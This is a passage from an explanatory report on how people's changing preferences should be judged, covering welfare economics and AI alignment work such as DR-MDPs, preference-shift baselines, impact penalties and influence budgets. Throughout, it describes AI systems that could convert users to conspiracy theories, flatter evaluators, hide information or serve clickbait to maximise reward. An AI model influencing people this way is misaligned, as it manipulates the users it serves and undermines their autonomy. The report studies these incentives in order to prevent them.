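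To treat this as a judgment about her welfare, he needs what he calls the Improvement Axiom, the assumption that people would rather go through a series of improvements than stay where they are, even though they know their tastes will change on the way. He also needs to know that no series of improvements leads back to its starting point. Otherwise, a person could feel that her life was getting better at every step and end up with exactly what she had at first. Galbraith compared people who praise production for satisfying the wants it creates to someone who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with the wheel it is turning.

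In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) proved that if there are no such circles, and some further assumptions hold, a single function V ranks everything a person could consume. V is higher for y than for x exactly when a series of improvements leads from x to y. V also describes what she will buy in the long run, once her tastes have adjusted. In the 2013 paper, he connects this result to the condition on pairs of situations and shows when that condition rules out circles.

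It isn't always enough. He gives an example with three options, which we can think of as jobs:

| Job she is used to | Likes best | Likes second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Teacher | Clerk | Nurse |
| Teacher | Nurse | Teacher | Clerk |
| Nurse | Clerk | Nurse | Teacher |

A clerk becomes a teacher, then a nurse, then a clerk again. She never wants to go back to the job she has just left, so the condition holds for every pair of jobs, but after three improvements she is back in her original job.

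Von Weizsäcker excludes such cases by assuming, among other things, that preferences are continuous over goods that people can have in slightly larger or smaller amounts. He says his 2005 proof does not carry over to goods that come only in whole units. The result therefore suits goods like bread and heating better than a choice between careers in medicine and law.

The 2005 theorem also assumes that a person with a given budget ends up with the same habits whatever tastes she started with. If that is false, she may settle into a way of life that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would have suited her better.

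Some people may not satisfy the condition on pairs. Von Weizsäcker calls tastes "anti-adaptive" if having something makes a person value it less compared with the alternatives. Someone with such tastes can keep switching among the same options indefinitely. Von Weizsäcker thinks these tastes are unusual, citing a large body of research on consumer habits which finds that people who bought more of something in the past tend to want more of it now. This research supports his view of ordinary shopping, but it is weaker evidence about products whose sellers try to make customers dissatisfied with last year's model.

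His main results cover tastes that change only through a person's own consumption, though he sketches an extension to influence between people. A seller who can change tastes directly poses a harder problem. Suppose a company persuades a customer that the blue phone is better than the red one and, after she has bought it, that the red one is better after all. Each purchase is an improvement by her tastes at the time. So the function V exists only if nobody has this much control over her. Hayek's reply depends on a similar condition.

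Von Weizsäcker also argues that markets let entrepreneurs introduce products that most people would have rejected in advance but approve of later. This does happen, but if people's tastes adapt, their later approval is weak evidence that the product was an improvement.

### Choosing what to want

In the models so far, people's tastes are the result of what they consume or of what a seller tells them. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, let people take part in the process. A person in their theory adopts a worldview, which then shapes how she judges her experiences. In choosing one, she considers what she would do if she held it, and she judges the result partly by her present worldview and partly by the new one. In one version she maximises:

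$$(1-\lambda)\,U(\alpha', z(\alpha')) + \lambda\,U(\alpha, z(\alpha'))$$

Here α is her present worldview, α′ is the one she might adopt, and z(α′) is what she would do if she adopted it. U is the value of an action as judged from a given worldview. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on her present worldview. Bernheim and colleagues call the trait that sets these weights *mindset flexibility*.

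Suppose the student now values law at 6 and medicine at 3, and could come to see the world in a way that would make medicine worth 9 and law only 2. If she keeps her present worldview, she studies law and scores 6. If she adopts the new one, she studies medicine, which is worth 9 by the new worldview and 3 by the old, so she scores 9 − 6λ. She changes her mind if λ is below 1/2. (These figures are also this report's own.)

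Elster similarly described people who set out to change their own desires. With the theory, we can say how far someone's present values hold her back. But λ describes how a particular person decides, and it doesn't follow that her present values *ought* to have that much weight in judging her welfare.

She can still be influenced even if she chooses her own worldview. In the appendix, Bernheim and colleagues analyse a case in which worldviews lie on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who chooses by the formula above goes all the way to one end of the scale, and which end depends on whether she starts above or below a threshold. If a daughter started close to the threshold, her father would only have to move her slightly across it, and her own choices would then take her to the end he wanted. He could also control which worldviews she had heard of.

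### Five standards applied to one case

Suppose a woman values an evening of playing the piano at 6 and an evening of watching videos at 4, so she spends her evenings at the piano. A video company then redesigns its app to show her whatever keeps her watching. A few months later, she values the piano at 3 and videos at 7, and she watches every evening. She can still play the piano, and she wishes she still wanted to.

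| Standard | How it applies to her | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tastes | Her evenings were worth 6 and are now worth 4 | Worse off |
| Final tastes | Her evenings were worth 3 and are now worth 7 | Better off |
| Agreement between initial and final tastes | They disagree | None |
| Higher-order preferences | She would rather want to play the piano | Worse off |
| Opportunity | She can still do either | No worse off |

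The first two standards, the consumer's initial tastes and her final tastes, have the same faults here as in measures of freedom. Judging by her initial tastes would also mean treating a good teacher's influence as harm, and judging by her final tastes means crediting the company for changing her.

Requiring agreement avoids both faults but often yields no verdict, especially about people whose tastes have changed a great deal. It is still enough to conclude that the advertising campaign that cost 7 was bad and that Steedman's buyers lose.

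*Higher-order preferences* are preferences about what to prefer. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues for using them in welfare economics because they indicate what people identify with and who they want to become. Von Weizsäcker objects that economists who rely on higher-order preferences usually assume these are fixed, which is the kind of assumption they were trying to avoid. The company could also influence these preferences, which is a problem for any test of what a person endorses.

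Steedman discusses a version of this standard that is harder to evade. The philosopher Roger Crisp argued that many people have a strong higher-order desire not to be manipulated by others without their knowledge and for no good reason. If she has that desire, the company can frustrate it by the way it changes her tastes, even if she ends up delighted with the videos. But to apply this standard, we would need to know which influences are manipulative.

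Robert Sugden would replace preference satisfaction as the standard with what people have the opportunity to do. This avoids having to decide whether the pianist or the video watcher is the right judge of her life. But like POWER, the standard doesn't capture what the company did, and a bigger choice of videos would even count in the company's favour.

Whether the new tastes come from better information also matters. Steedman separates people's preferences among products from their preferences about what products do for them. Someone who learns that a soap removes stains may switch to it without wanting anything new from soap. The philosopher James Griffin held that satisfying well-informed preferences is worth more, so her new preference should count for more than her old one. Steedman points out that this leaves open how much more, which we would need to know if one option were slightly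 better by her informed preferences but far worse by her uninformed ones.

When an advertisement changes what a consumer wants from soap, better information can't settle whether she is better off. An advertisement can also make its own claim true. Steedman imagines a campaign which suggests that a product is very fashionable. The claim is false at first, but it becomes true once enough people believe it. Anyone who then buys the product because it is fashionable is perfectly well informed.

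## Decision models in which the person's reward function can change

Economists mostly apply these standards to changes in taste that have already happened, but the designer of an AI system has to choose a standard in advance because the system will choose its actions by that standard. Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order her fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should obey. If it was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, it may also have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy once she stops worrying.

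The example of Alice comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, in which Carroll and colleagues introduced DR-MDPs. Unlike the formula for POWER, a DR-MDP includes a variable for the person's current goal, which an AI system's actions can change.

### What the model contains

A DR-MDP has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

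S is the set of states of the outside world, and A is the set of actions the AI system can take. Θ (theta) is the set of mental states the person could be in, and each mental state θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition function 𝒯(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next world state s′ and the next mental state θ′. One action can therefore change both what happens to the person and the reward function she judges it by.

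Each reward function scores every step, including steps at which the person is in a different mental state. For example, a sober woman can have firm views about who should hold her car keys when she is drunk, and she may disagree with them once she is drunk.

A mental state covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because Carroll and colleagues take a person's reward function to be whatever the best available method of learning what she wants would output if applied to her now. Such methods can't cleanly separate what she values from what she believes or how hungry she is. The father who falsely says that the law school has closed and the father who teaches his daughter to despise lawyers would therefore both be changing θ. A modeller could treat beliefs separately, but would then have to decide how they should affect the score. One option is to score each step as the daughter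 would if her beliefs were true.

A policy is optimal for a mental state θ if it earns the highest total reward by that state's standards over all H steps, where H is the *horizon*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[R_\theta(1) + \dots + R_\theta(H)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R_\theta(1) + \dots + R_\theta(H)\big] \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

Here π\* is the optimal policy, and R_θ(1) is the score that mental state θ gives to the first step.

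A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every mental state the person could reach. Two versions of a person can differ a lot without causing ambiguity, as long as the same policy is best by both their standards.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can either do nothing or show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist from the next step on. If it then does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows. (The scores for doing nothing come from a second example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.)

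| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

It is unclear what the system should do here, because natural Bob wants it never to show him such things, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while the conspiracy theorist wants it always to show them.

One rule that seems sensible is *real-time reward*, which scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20, while showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 and then 100, for a total of 0. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 and influencing him scores 100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the system scores highest by converting him, because the −100 comes only once and Bob likes what he sees at every later step. A recommender that learns from clicks over a long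 horizon optimises something similar, since each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

If Bob judges everything by the preferences he ends up with, converting him is the better choice even over a single step, because it scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this *final reward* to a common way of training language models, in which people compare finished answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A model trained this way may learn to flatter its judges or hide information from them. The comparison is loose, because it treats a reader's mental state as changing with each word she reads.

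*Initial reward* avoids both problems if Bob starts in his natural state, because the system then leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he returns to his natural state and hates them, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will probably say he wants more conspiracy theories.

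A defender of real-time reward can reply that if the scores are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. This follows only if scores from different mental states are on the same scale and it makes sense to add them up. Natural Bob can't settle the matter by giving a score far below −100, even if he really dreads being converted, because the conspiracy theorist could raise his own score in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

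Maximizing real-time reward can even go against what every version of a person wants. In another of the paper's examples, a person in her ordinary state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In her influenced state, she scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction, which earns 15 over three steps. Influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0, 20 and 25, totaling 45, because the influenced version scores both options higher. Someone who takes those scores as a measure of happiness might accept this result, but Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a judgment all her versions share.

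### Derek's ambition

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which trusting the earlier self is less attractive than in Bob's case. A character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

According to Derek's initial reward function, the assistant should turn him into a poet and keep him writing, although once he is a poet he would score every step of that life at −10. A system that ignores changes in what people want can still have an incentive to cause them. In this case, the way to give Derek what he first wanted is to make him a poet, which changes what he wants.

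Under final reward, the assistant's best plan is to keep Derek writing until the last step and then stop. Derek recovers his old ambition at the end, so he approves of all the writing he hated at the time.

Carroll and colleagues judge that the assistant should leave Derek alone. That is open to dispute, since Derek accepted in advance that poetry might make him unhappy. But it is hard to justify giving no weight to the later Derek, who would have to live with the result.

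### Eight objectives

The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose evaluation should count. Three of them (natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD) refer to what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Influence it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the person as she is then | Changes that make her later scores higher | Converts Bob |
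| Final reward | For every step, the person as she is at the end | Anything that leaves her approving | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | For every step, the person as she is at the start | Keeping her as she is, or changing her if her first goals require it | Locks in a Bob who starts as a conspiracy theorist; makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each step without the system | Whatever serves that person's wants | Makes Derek a poet; gives no credit for helping people improve beyond that |
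| Constrained real-time reward | At each step, the person as she is then | None, since the system may not alter how she would have changed anyway | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, for the next step only | Influence that pays off at once | Serves clickbait; can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One mental state that the designer chooses | Whatever serves the wants of that state | Gives no guidance on which state to choose |
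| ParetoUD | Every mental state she could reach | Only changes that all of them rate at least as highly as doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

The clickbait in the table comes from an example in which a recommender can serve either news or clickbait. A reader who still trusts the site scores clickbait higher at first, but clickbait disillusions her, and her later scores fall. A myopic system serves clickbait because it ignores those later scores. Initial reward and natural shifts reward do no better, since both keep using the scores of a reader who is not yet disillusioned. Real-time reward with a longer horizon leads the recommender to serve news until the last step. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

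But a longer horizon also gives a system time to gain reward by converting someone like Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of DR-MDPs with two mental states, no chance events and no way back from the second state. In this class, if the person's average long-run score is higher after the change than it could be without it, a long enough horizon always makes the change optimal under real-time reward.

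It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a recommender always picks whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest overall session. It chooses only one video at a time, but if its owners keep retraining it on the sessions it produces, and its predictions are accurate, its choices approach those of a system that plans the entire session.

The paper applies all eight objectives to five small examples. Constrained real-time reward leads to inaction in all five, if serving ordinary news counts as inaction, and ParetoUD does so in four. The other six objectives each lead to influence that Carroll and colleagues consider undesirable in at least one example, although for privileged reward this depends on which mental state the designer chooses. Because they built the examples by hand, the results show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail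 with real people. They also used their own judgments about what is desirable, and they expect some readers to disagree. They conclude that designers face a trade-off between restricting a system to help that no version of the person would object to and deciding for themselves which influence is acceptable.

### Giving every possible self a veto

ParetoUD deserves a closer look because it is the most direct attempt to avoid choosing between a person's selves. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*. A policy π has this property if every reachable mental state rates it at least as highly as the policy of doing nothing:

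$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} R_\theta\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\left[\sum_{t} R_\theta\right] \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one mental state without being worse for another. Natural Bob scores a life of conspiracy theories at −100 per step and inaction at 10, so he vetoes his conversion.

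This is stricter than requiring a consumer's old and new tastes to agree, and stricter than the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a nudge is legitimate if the person approves of it both before and afterwards. Under ParetoUD, the person's disapproval in any mental state they could reach is enough for a veto, even if they never reach that state.

The objective does allow some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could talk Taylor into either. The future cook would rather be a cook and the future teacher would rather be a teacher, but every version of Taylor thinks staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits the system to push Taylor towards either career, but doesn't determine which. Carroll and colleagues break the tie arbitrarily, though they suggest that methods for sharing gains fairly between people might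 do better. If the system's owner sold cookery courses, it could break every such tie in favour of cooking, and no version of any customer would prefer that the system had done nothing. The owner would still have a great deal of power over what its customers want.

The veto also depends on what the system can do to people. If it could make Taylor love being undecided, that version of Taylor would count as reachable and would veto both careers. The system would then have to leave Taylor undecided, even if it would never use this ability.

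All of a person's possible selves can also approve of an influence that burdens him. In one example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the system can get him to two by frightening him into aiming for three. All his possible selves think he should drink more than one unit, so they all rate this above doing nothing, and ParetoUD permits it. But he is now anxious and still short of his target, and his score for each day falls from −1 to −5. The anxiety doesn't affect the ratings because each self compares the two courses of events with its own level of anxiety held fixed. Carroll and colleagues mark this case as hard to assess.

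### Making the mental state part of the world

An ordinary MDP could include the person's mental state in the state of the world, alongside the weather and the contents of her fridge, and use one reward function that takes both into account. Carroll and colleagues argue that this would not avoid the problem that DR-MDPs raise, much as adding B's goal to the state of the corridor did not make her POWER respond to persuasion.

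Each state would be a pair (s, θ), and a step would lead from (s, θ) to (s′, θ′). The combined reward function must assign a number to that step. If the number is R_θ, the step's score under the reward function the person has when the step begins, then the system is maximising real-time reward and will convert Bob. The modeller has then chosen one of the eight objectives, perhaps without noticing. If the modeller does not specify how the number depends on θ and θ′, the original question remains unanswered.

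The ordinary notation also makes some possible answers harder to express. Bob in his natural state has a view about a future in which he happily watches conspiracy theories. A DR-MDP records that view because R_θ also scores steps at which Bob is no longer in state θ. A reward function that scores each step only from Bob's mental state at that step omits that view.

Once a modeller has chosen an objective, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP. They store the whole history in the state, set every reward to zero until the end, and then give the history the total that the objective assigns to it. This reward function never changes, but the modeller must decide whose judgments count before writing it down.

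### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can do nothing or nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she scores inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge energises her, and she then scores nudges at 100 and inaction at −100. She applies these new scores even to times when she will be tired, though she knows she won't want a nudge then.

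The numbers and transitions are the same as in Bob's case, so any objective that depends only on this structure must give the same result in both cases. But many people who think the system should leave Bob alone would approve of it nudging Diana. If they are right about both, no such objective gets both cases right, and the mathematical structure of a DR-MDP isn't always enough to determine which of a person's preferences have authority.

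The conclusion depends on the "if" condition, because someone who thinks the trainer should respect Diana's wish to stay on the couch can apply one rule to both cases. Carroll and colleagues recognise this and accept that nudging her could be paternalistic.

Another reply is that the model leaves out something relevant that would distinguish Diana from Bob. With two simple cases, a designer who knows which is which can easily write a separate rule for each. This is much harder for a social media system that affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every relevant fact, or get people to reflect all of those facts in their scores.

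As the reply indicates, the transition function records that a workout changes Diana and that conspiracy theories change Bob, but not how they do so. If the difference is that Bob ends up with false beliefs, or that his change bypassed his judgment, a model needs to represent that. Its designer would then need a standard for good reasoning or an account of manipulation, and philosophers disagree about both.

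Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add some structure of this kind. They treat alignment as the problem of controlling how people's preferences develop, and divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. This might separate the two cases. Diana's wish to stay on the couch is a short-term want, and a nudge could serve a commitment to fitness that she holds even when she is tired. But conspiracy theories can change a person's identity and values too, so deferring to the deepest layer of a person's current preferences isn't enough. Kanwal and Tran also want preferences to develop in ways that are "reflectively endorsed, epistemically grounded, bounded against manipulation". Those conditions would probably rule out Bob's conversion, but a designer who applied them would face the same disputes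 about good reasoning and manipulation.

A further difficulty, from their review of the psychology, is that people's stated preferences can depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the reward function for each mental state was already known, to show that the problem remains even then. If Kanwal and Tran are right that asking people what they want helps to form their answers, a system that asks Bob for his scores may already be influencing him.

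## The baseline problem: influence compared with what

To find out whether asking Bob for his scores changes them, we would need to know what he would have wanted if nobody had asked. Lukes's account of power has the same problem, because the father exercises power over his daughter only if she would otherwise have wanted something else. Carroll and colleagues write in their paper on DR-MDPs that anyone who says an AI system influenced a person has to answer "relative to what?"

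To judge whether something influenced a person's preferences, we compare them with the preferences she would have had under a different course of events, called the *baseline*. Nobody can observe the baseline directly, since she lives through only one course of events. An experimenter can observe a similar group of people, but first has to decide what that group will experience instead of the influence.

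### Five candidates

Take a student who starts the school year wanting to be a lawyer at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Left to herself, she would join the debating club and reach 70 by the summer. Instead, she spends the year talking to an AI careers adviser and ends at 60. (All the figures about this student are invented for illustration.)

The adviser's influence on her interest in law is +10 if we compare her final interest with what it was at the start, and −10 if we compare it with what it would have been without the advice. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether we say the adviser made her more or less interested in law.

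Now suppose a different adviser keeps her at 50 all year. Its influence is 0 if we measure from where she started, so it seems to have left her alone. But its influence is −20 if we measure from where she would have drifted without it, which is twice the size of the first adviser's.

There are at least three other baselines. We could replace the adviser with a standard or random system, such as one that shows her articles about careers in no particular order. We could replace the adviser with an ordinary human, such as the school's careers teacher. Or we could ask what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought them over.

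| Baseline | Her interest in law at the baseline | Adviser that leaves her at 60 | Adviser that holds her at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial preference | 50 | +10 | 0 |
| Her drift if the adviser does nothing | 70 | −10 | −20 |
| Her drift under a random or standard system | 65 | −5 | −15 |
| An ordinary human in the adviser's place | 55 | +5 | −5 |
| What she would want after informed reflection | 80 | −20 | −30 |

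The last row measures how far she ends up from the 80 she would want on reflection, which is slightly different from the adviser's influence. Without the adviser, she would still have ended at 70, which is 10 short. To find the adviser's influence, we have to compare her shortfalls with and without it. The first adviser left her 20 short instead of 10, so it moved her 10 points further from her considered view. But this calculation also uses her drift, and the figure of 80 is hard to check because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the states of mind people aspire to may be out of reach in practice.

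An AI assistant could keep someone's preferences from changing without anyone planning it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates users whose AI assistants each keep a model of what their user has valued in the past. The more convincing the assistant is and the more the user relies on it, the more it pulls her values back towards that old model. This effect is assumed in the simulation, not observed in real users, but it is plausible. For example, a careers adviser might keep suggesting whatever suited a student in September. If this kept her preferences from changing, anyone who measured the adviser's influence from her initial preference would find none.

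### Baselines in research on side effects

AI researchers met this choice earlier, when they tried to stop robots from doing incidental damage. One method subtracts a penalty from the robot's reward according to how far the world has departed from a baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write it in roughly this form:

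$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

R_spec is the reward for the task, b_t is the baseline state at time t, d is the distance between the actual state and the baseline, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

If the baseline is the robot's starting state, the robot loses reward for changes it didn't cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reports this *interference* in its experiments. *Low impact agency* (2023) decides against this baseline because the stagnation it would encourage seems undesirable in the real world. Similarly, a careers adviser that lost reward whenever the student moved away from 50 would have a reason to talk her out of joining the debating club.

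A baseline of what would have happened if the robot had never acted avoids this, but leads to *offsetting*. In the standard example, the robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. After collecting the reward, it puts the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Similarly, if an AI chemistry tutor earned a reward when its pupil passed the exam and a penalty for changing what he wanted, it would have a reason to put him off chemistry afterwards.

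Researchers can also compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which gives the robot no reason to undo its work, though sometimes we want it to. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot takes the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty. Similarly, an adviser that had frightened the student with a false rumour would gain nothing by correcting it.

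Interference and offsetting arise when a system is rewarded or penalised relative to a baseline. A researcher who only wants to measure influence after the fact doesn't have to worry about them, but she still has to choose a baseline.

### Natural preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, choose a baseline for systems that decide which items a user sees. Their ideal baseline is how the user's preferences would develop if she could see and take in everything available and had full control over how she changed. Since no such user exists, they instead use a recommender that shows items at random, and call the resulting changes *natural preference shifts*.

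They claim only that a system which stays close to these shifts is unlikely to do much harm, not that the shifts are good. To measure closeness, they take the items a user picks under the new system and score them twice, once by the preferences she has under that system and once by the preferences she would have had under the random one. If the new system has given her a taste for celebrity gossip, the gossip she reads will score well the first time and badly the second. But the two scores can agree even when the preferences differ. Suppose the system led a listener to classical music, and she would otherwise have come to love jazz. She might give Gershwin the same score either way.

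They tested this in a simulation, with users whose preferences change by a rule adapted from Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences. One recommender learned to maximise long-term engagement alone. Another also had to choose items that suited users' initial preferences and their natural ones. The figures show how well the chosen items matched each set of preferences:

| Preferences used to judge the items | Engagement only | With the added terms |
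|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had under the random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender drove users towards one narrow set of tastes and then served those tastes well. The second lost some engagement, but its choices suited all three versions of the user. It was rewarded for suiting all three, so the result is evidence that designers can train a system to respect a baseline, but it doesn't show whether they picked the right one. Carroll and colleagues set up the simulation so that a recommender could gain by changing users' preferences, and they warn that real platforms may differ.

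The designers choose the random recommender, but what it shows depends on the catalogue. If four-fifths of a platform's videos are gossip, random recommendations will be mostly gossip too, and creators may have made those videos because an earlier recommender promoted them. Earlier recommenders also influence the initial preferences. Someone who has used the platform for ten years starts the experiment with preferences she developed through using them, and the added terms then favour keeping her close to those preferences.

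### Path-specific objectives

A designer can also use a baseline to remove a system's reason for influencing people, without trying to limit how much influence it has. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, begin by dividing the world into two parts. One part is *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say what we want from it and easy to do harm by manipulating it. A user's preferences are their main example. The method then works as follows:

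1. The designer picks a default action and estimates how the delicate part would develop after it.
2. For each action the system might take, the designer calculates the reward it would earn if the delicate part developed in that default way regardless.
3. The system learns to choose the action with the highest reward calculated like this.

Suppose the careers adviser earns a reward when the student gets a place she wants, and places at law school are scarce. An ordinary system could gain by talking her out of law. Under a path-specific objective with her unaided drift as the default, the reward is calculated as if her interest rises to 70 whatever the adviser says, so the adviser gains nothing by discouraging her.

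Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which is worth 10, and the long path is worth 1. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent takes the long one, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still standing there after a push. If the person falls in by accident, though, the path-specific agent adapts and takes the short path.

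The adviser could therefore still leave the student at 60, or at 20, as a side effect of something else it was doing. Farquhar and colleagues call the delicate part *stable* if such unmotivated side effects are unlikely to be bad, and their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable. They give an example where it isn't. The content that most interests a user, given his present views, might also radicalise him, and a recommender with no incentive to change his views would still show it to him.

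Something like this happened in their own simulation, where users grow more interested in any topic they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift.

Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate the default course. A designer can simulate a policy she trusts, write down a rule for how preferences usually develop, or assume they stay as they are. She also decides what counts as delicate, which they call a complicated ethical decision. Experiments alone can't supply the figures she needs beyond a single step, so she has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. If her trusted policy is last year's recommender, the new system learns to serve the tastes that the old one would have produced.

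### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting influence directly. They compare a person's expected preferences under the AI system's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

Here θ_t is the person's preference state at time t and d measures distance, so Δ(t) is the *divergence* from the baseline at that time. B is a cumulative budget for the whole period. The last condition is meant to limit how fast influence can grow, and Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as the largest permitted shift in a single step.

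Suppose the student's interest in law would rise by 5 points in each of four terms, from 50 to 70, and that with the adviser it rises by 2.5 points a term, to 60:

| | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 | Term 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | |
| With the adviser | 52.5 | 55 | 57.5 | 60 | |
| Divergence | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 25 |

With a budget of 30 and a step limit of 8, the adviser stays within the budget but breaks the step limit in the fourth term, although the gap never grows by more than 2.5 in a term. As written, the condition limits the size of the gap at each moment, not how fast it changes. A system could move her from 8 points below the baseline to 8 points above it in a single term and still comply. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each term's gap, including its direction, with the previous term's.

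The budget adds up the gap at every step, so it penalises lasting influence. A talk that raises a pupil's interest in chemistry by 10 points for a week uses very little of the budget, while a teacher who raises it by 10 points for life uses 10 points at every step.

Because the formula compares averages, it can also miss influence entirely. If an adviser is equally likely to push the student's interest up to 90 or down to 50, her expected interest is 70, the same as if the adviser had said nothing, so the divergence is zero. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing side effects, accounts for chance by comparing whole distributions of outcomes. The DR-MDP paper's definition of influence does too, counting any difference in the probabilities of the paths a person's preferences might take, but it only determines whether there is influence, not how much.

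Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open and say that it depends on the culture and the setting. It might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. With a human tutor as the baseline, an AI tutor could steer working-class pupils away from law without using any of its budget, if human tutors do the same.

### When there is no obvious alternative

For a news feed, "doing nothing" could mean showing a blank page, the newest posts, the most popular ones, a random selection or whatever last year's system would have chosen, and users would change in different ways under each. Inaction can also do harm. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a system driving a car on a motorway, which will probably crash if the system stops acting. A careers adviser that falls silent when a student asks whether she would make a good lawyer may discourage her more than any answer would. Carroll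 and colleagues assume in their DR-MDP paper that a do-nothing action exists, and advise extra caution wherever it is hard to say what that action would be.

It may be better to compare feeds with each other than to look for a single correct baseline. A researcher can establish that one feed left its users 8 points more interested in gossip than another did, without deciding what people would want with no feed. That comparison is enough to choose between the two feeds.

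Influence can also go undetected when either of two people would have had the same effect alone. Suppose the daughter would value a legal career at 60 if her family kept quiet. Either her father or her uncle could lower this to 20 alone, and it is still 20 when both speak. If the father had said nothing, the uncle would still have brought her to 20, so compared with that baseline the father had no influence. The same is true of the uncle, even though together they lowered her interest by 40.

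One remedy is to imagine the two men speaking one after the other, credit each with the change he adds, and average over both orders. Economists call the result the Shapley value. Whoever speaks first gets 40 and the other gets 0, so each averages 20, and the shares add up to the total. But if ten relatives, including the father, could each have produced the whole change alone, the father's share falls to 4, even though he is just as persuasive as before.

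We could instead compare a world in which only one of the men spoke with a world in which neither did. Each man then has an influence of 40, which adds up to 80, twice the actual change. If power is a capacity, as Lukes came to think, 40 seems the better figure, since either man could have turned her against the law without help. But the capacity is limited, because neither could have kept her at 60 by staying silent.

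A video platform can make the same excuse as the father by arguing that its users would have found the same gossip elsewhere. If the baseline is an ordinary human in the influencer's place, this excuse is built into the measure, because the measured influence is zero whenever any likely replacement would have had the same effect.

Several baselines fail for upbringing. A newborn has no view of lawyers to serve as her initial preference. A father who "does nothing" is either neglecting her or leaving her upbringing to somebody else. As Benton objected to Lukes, it is unclear whether a daughter raised entirely differently would be the same person.

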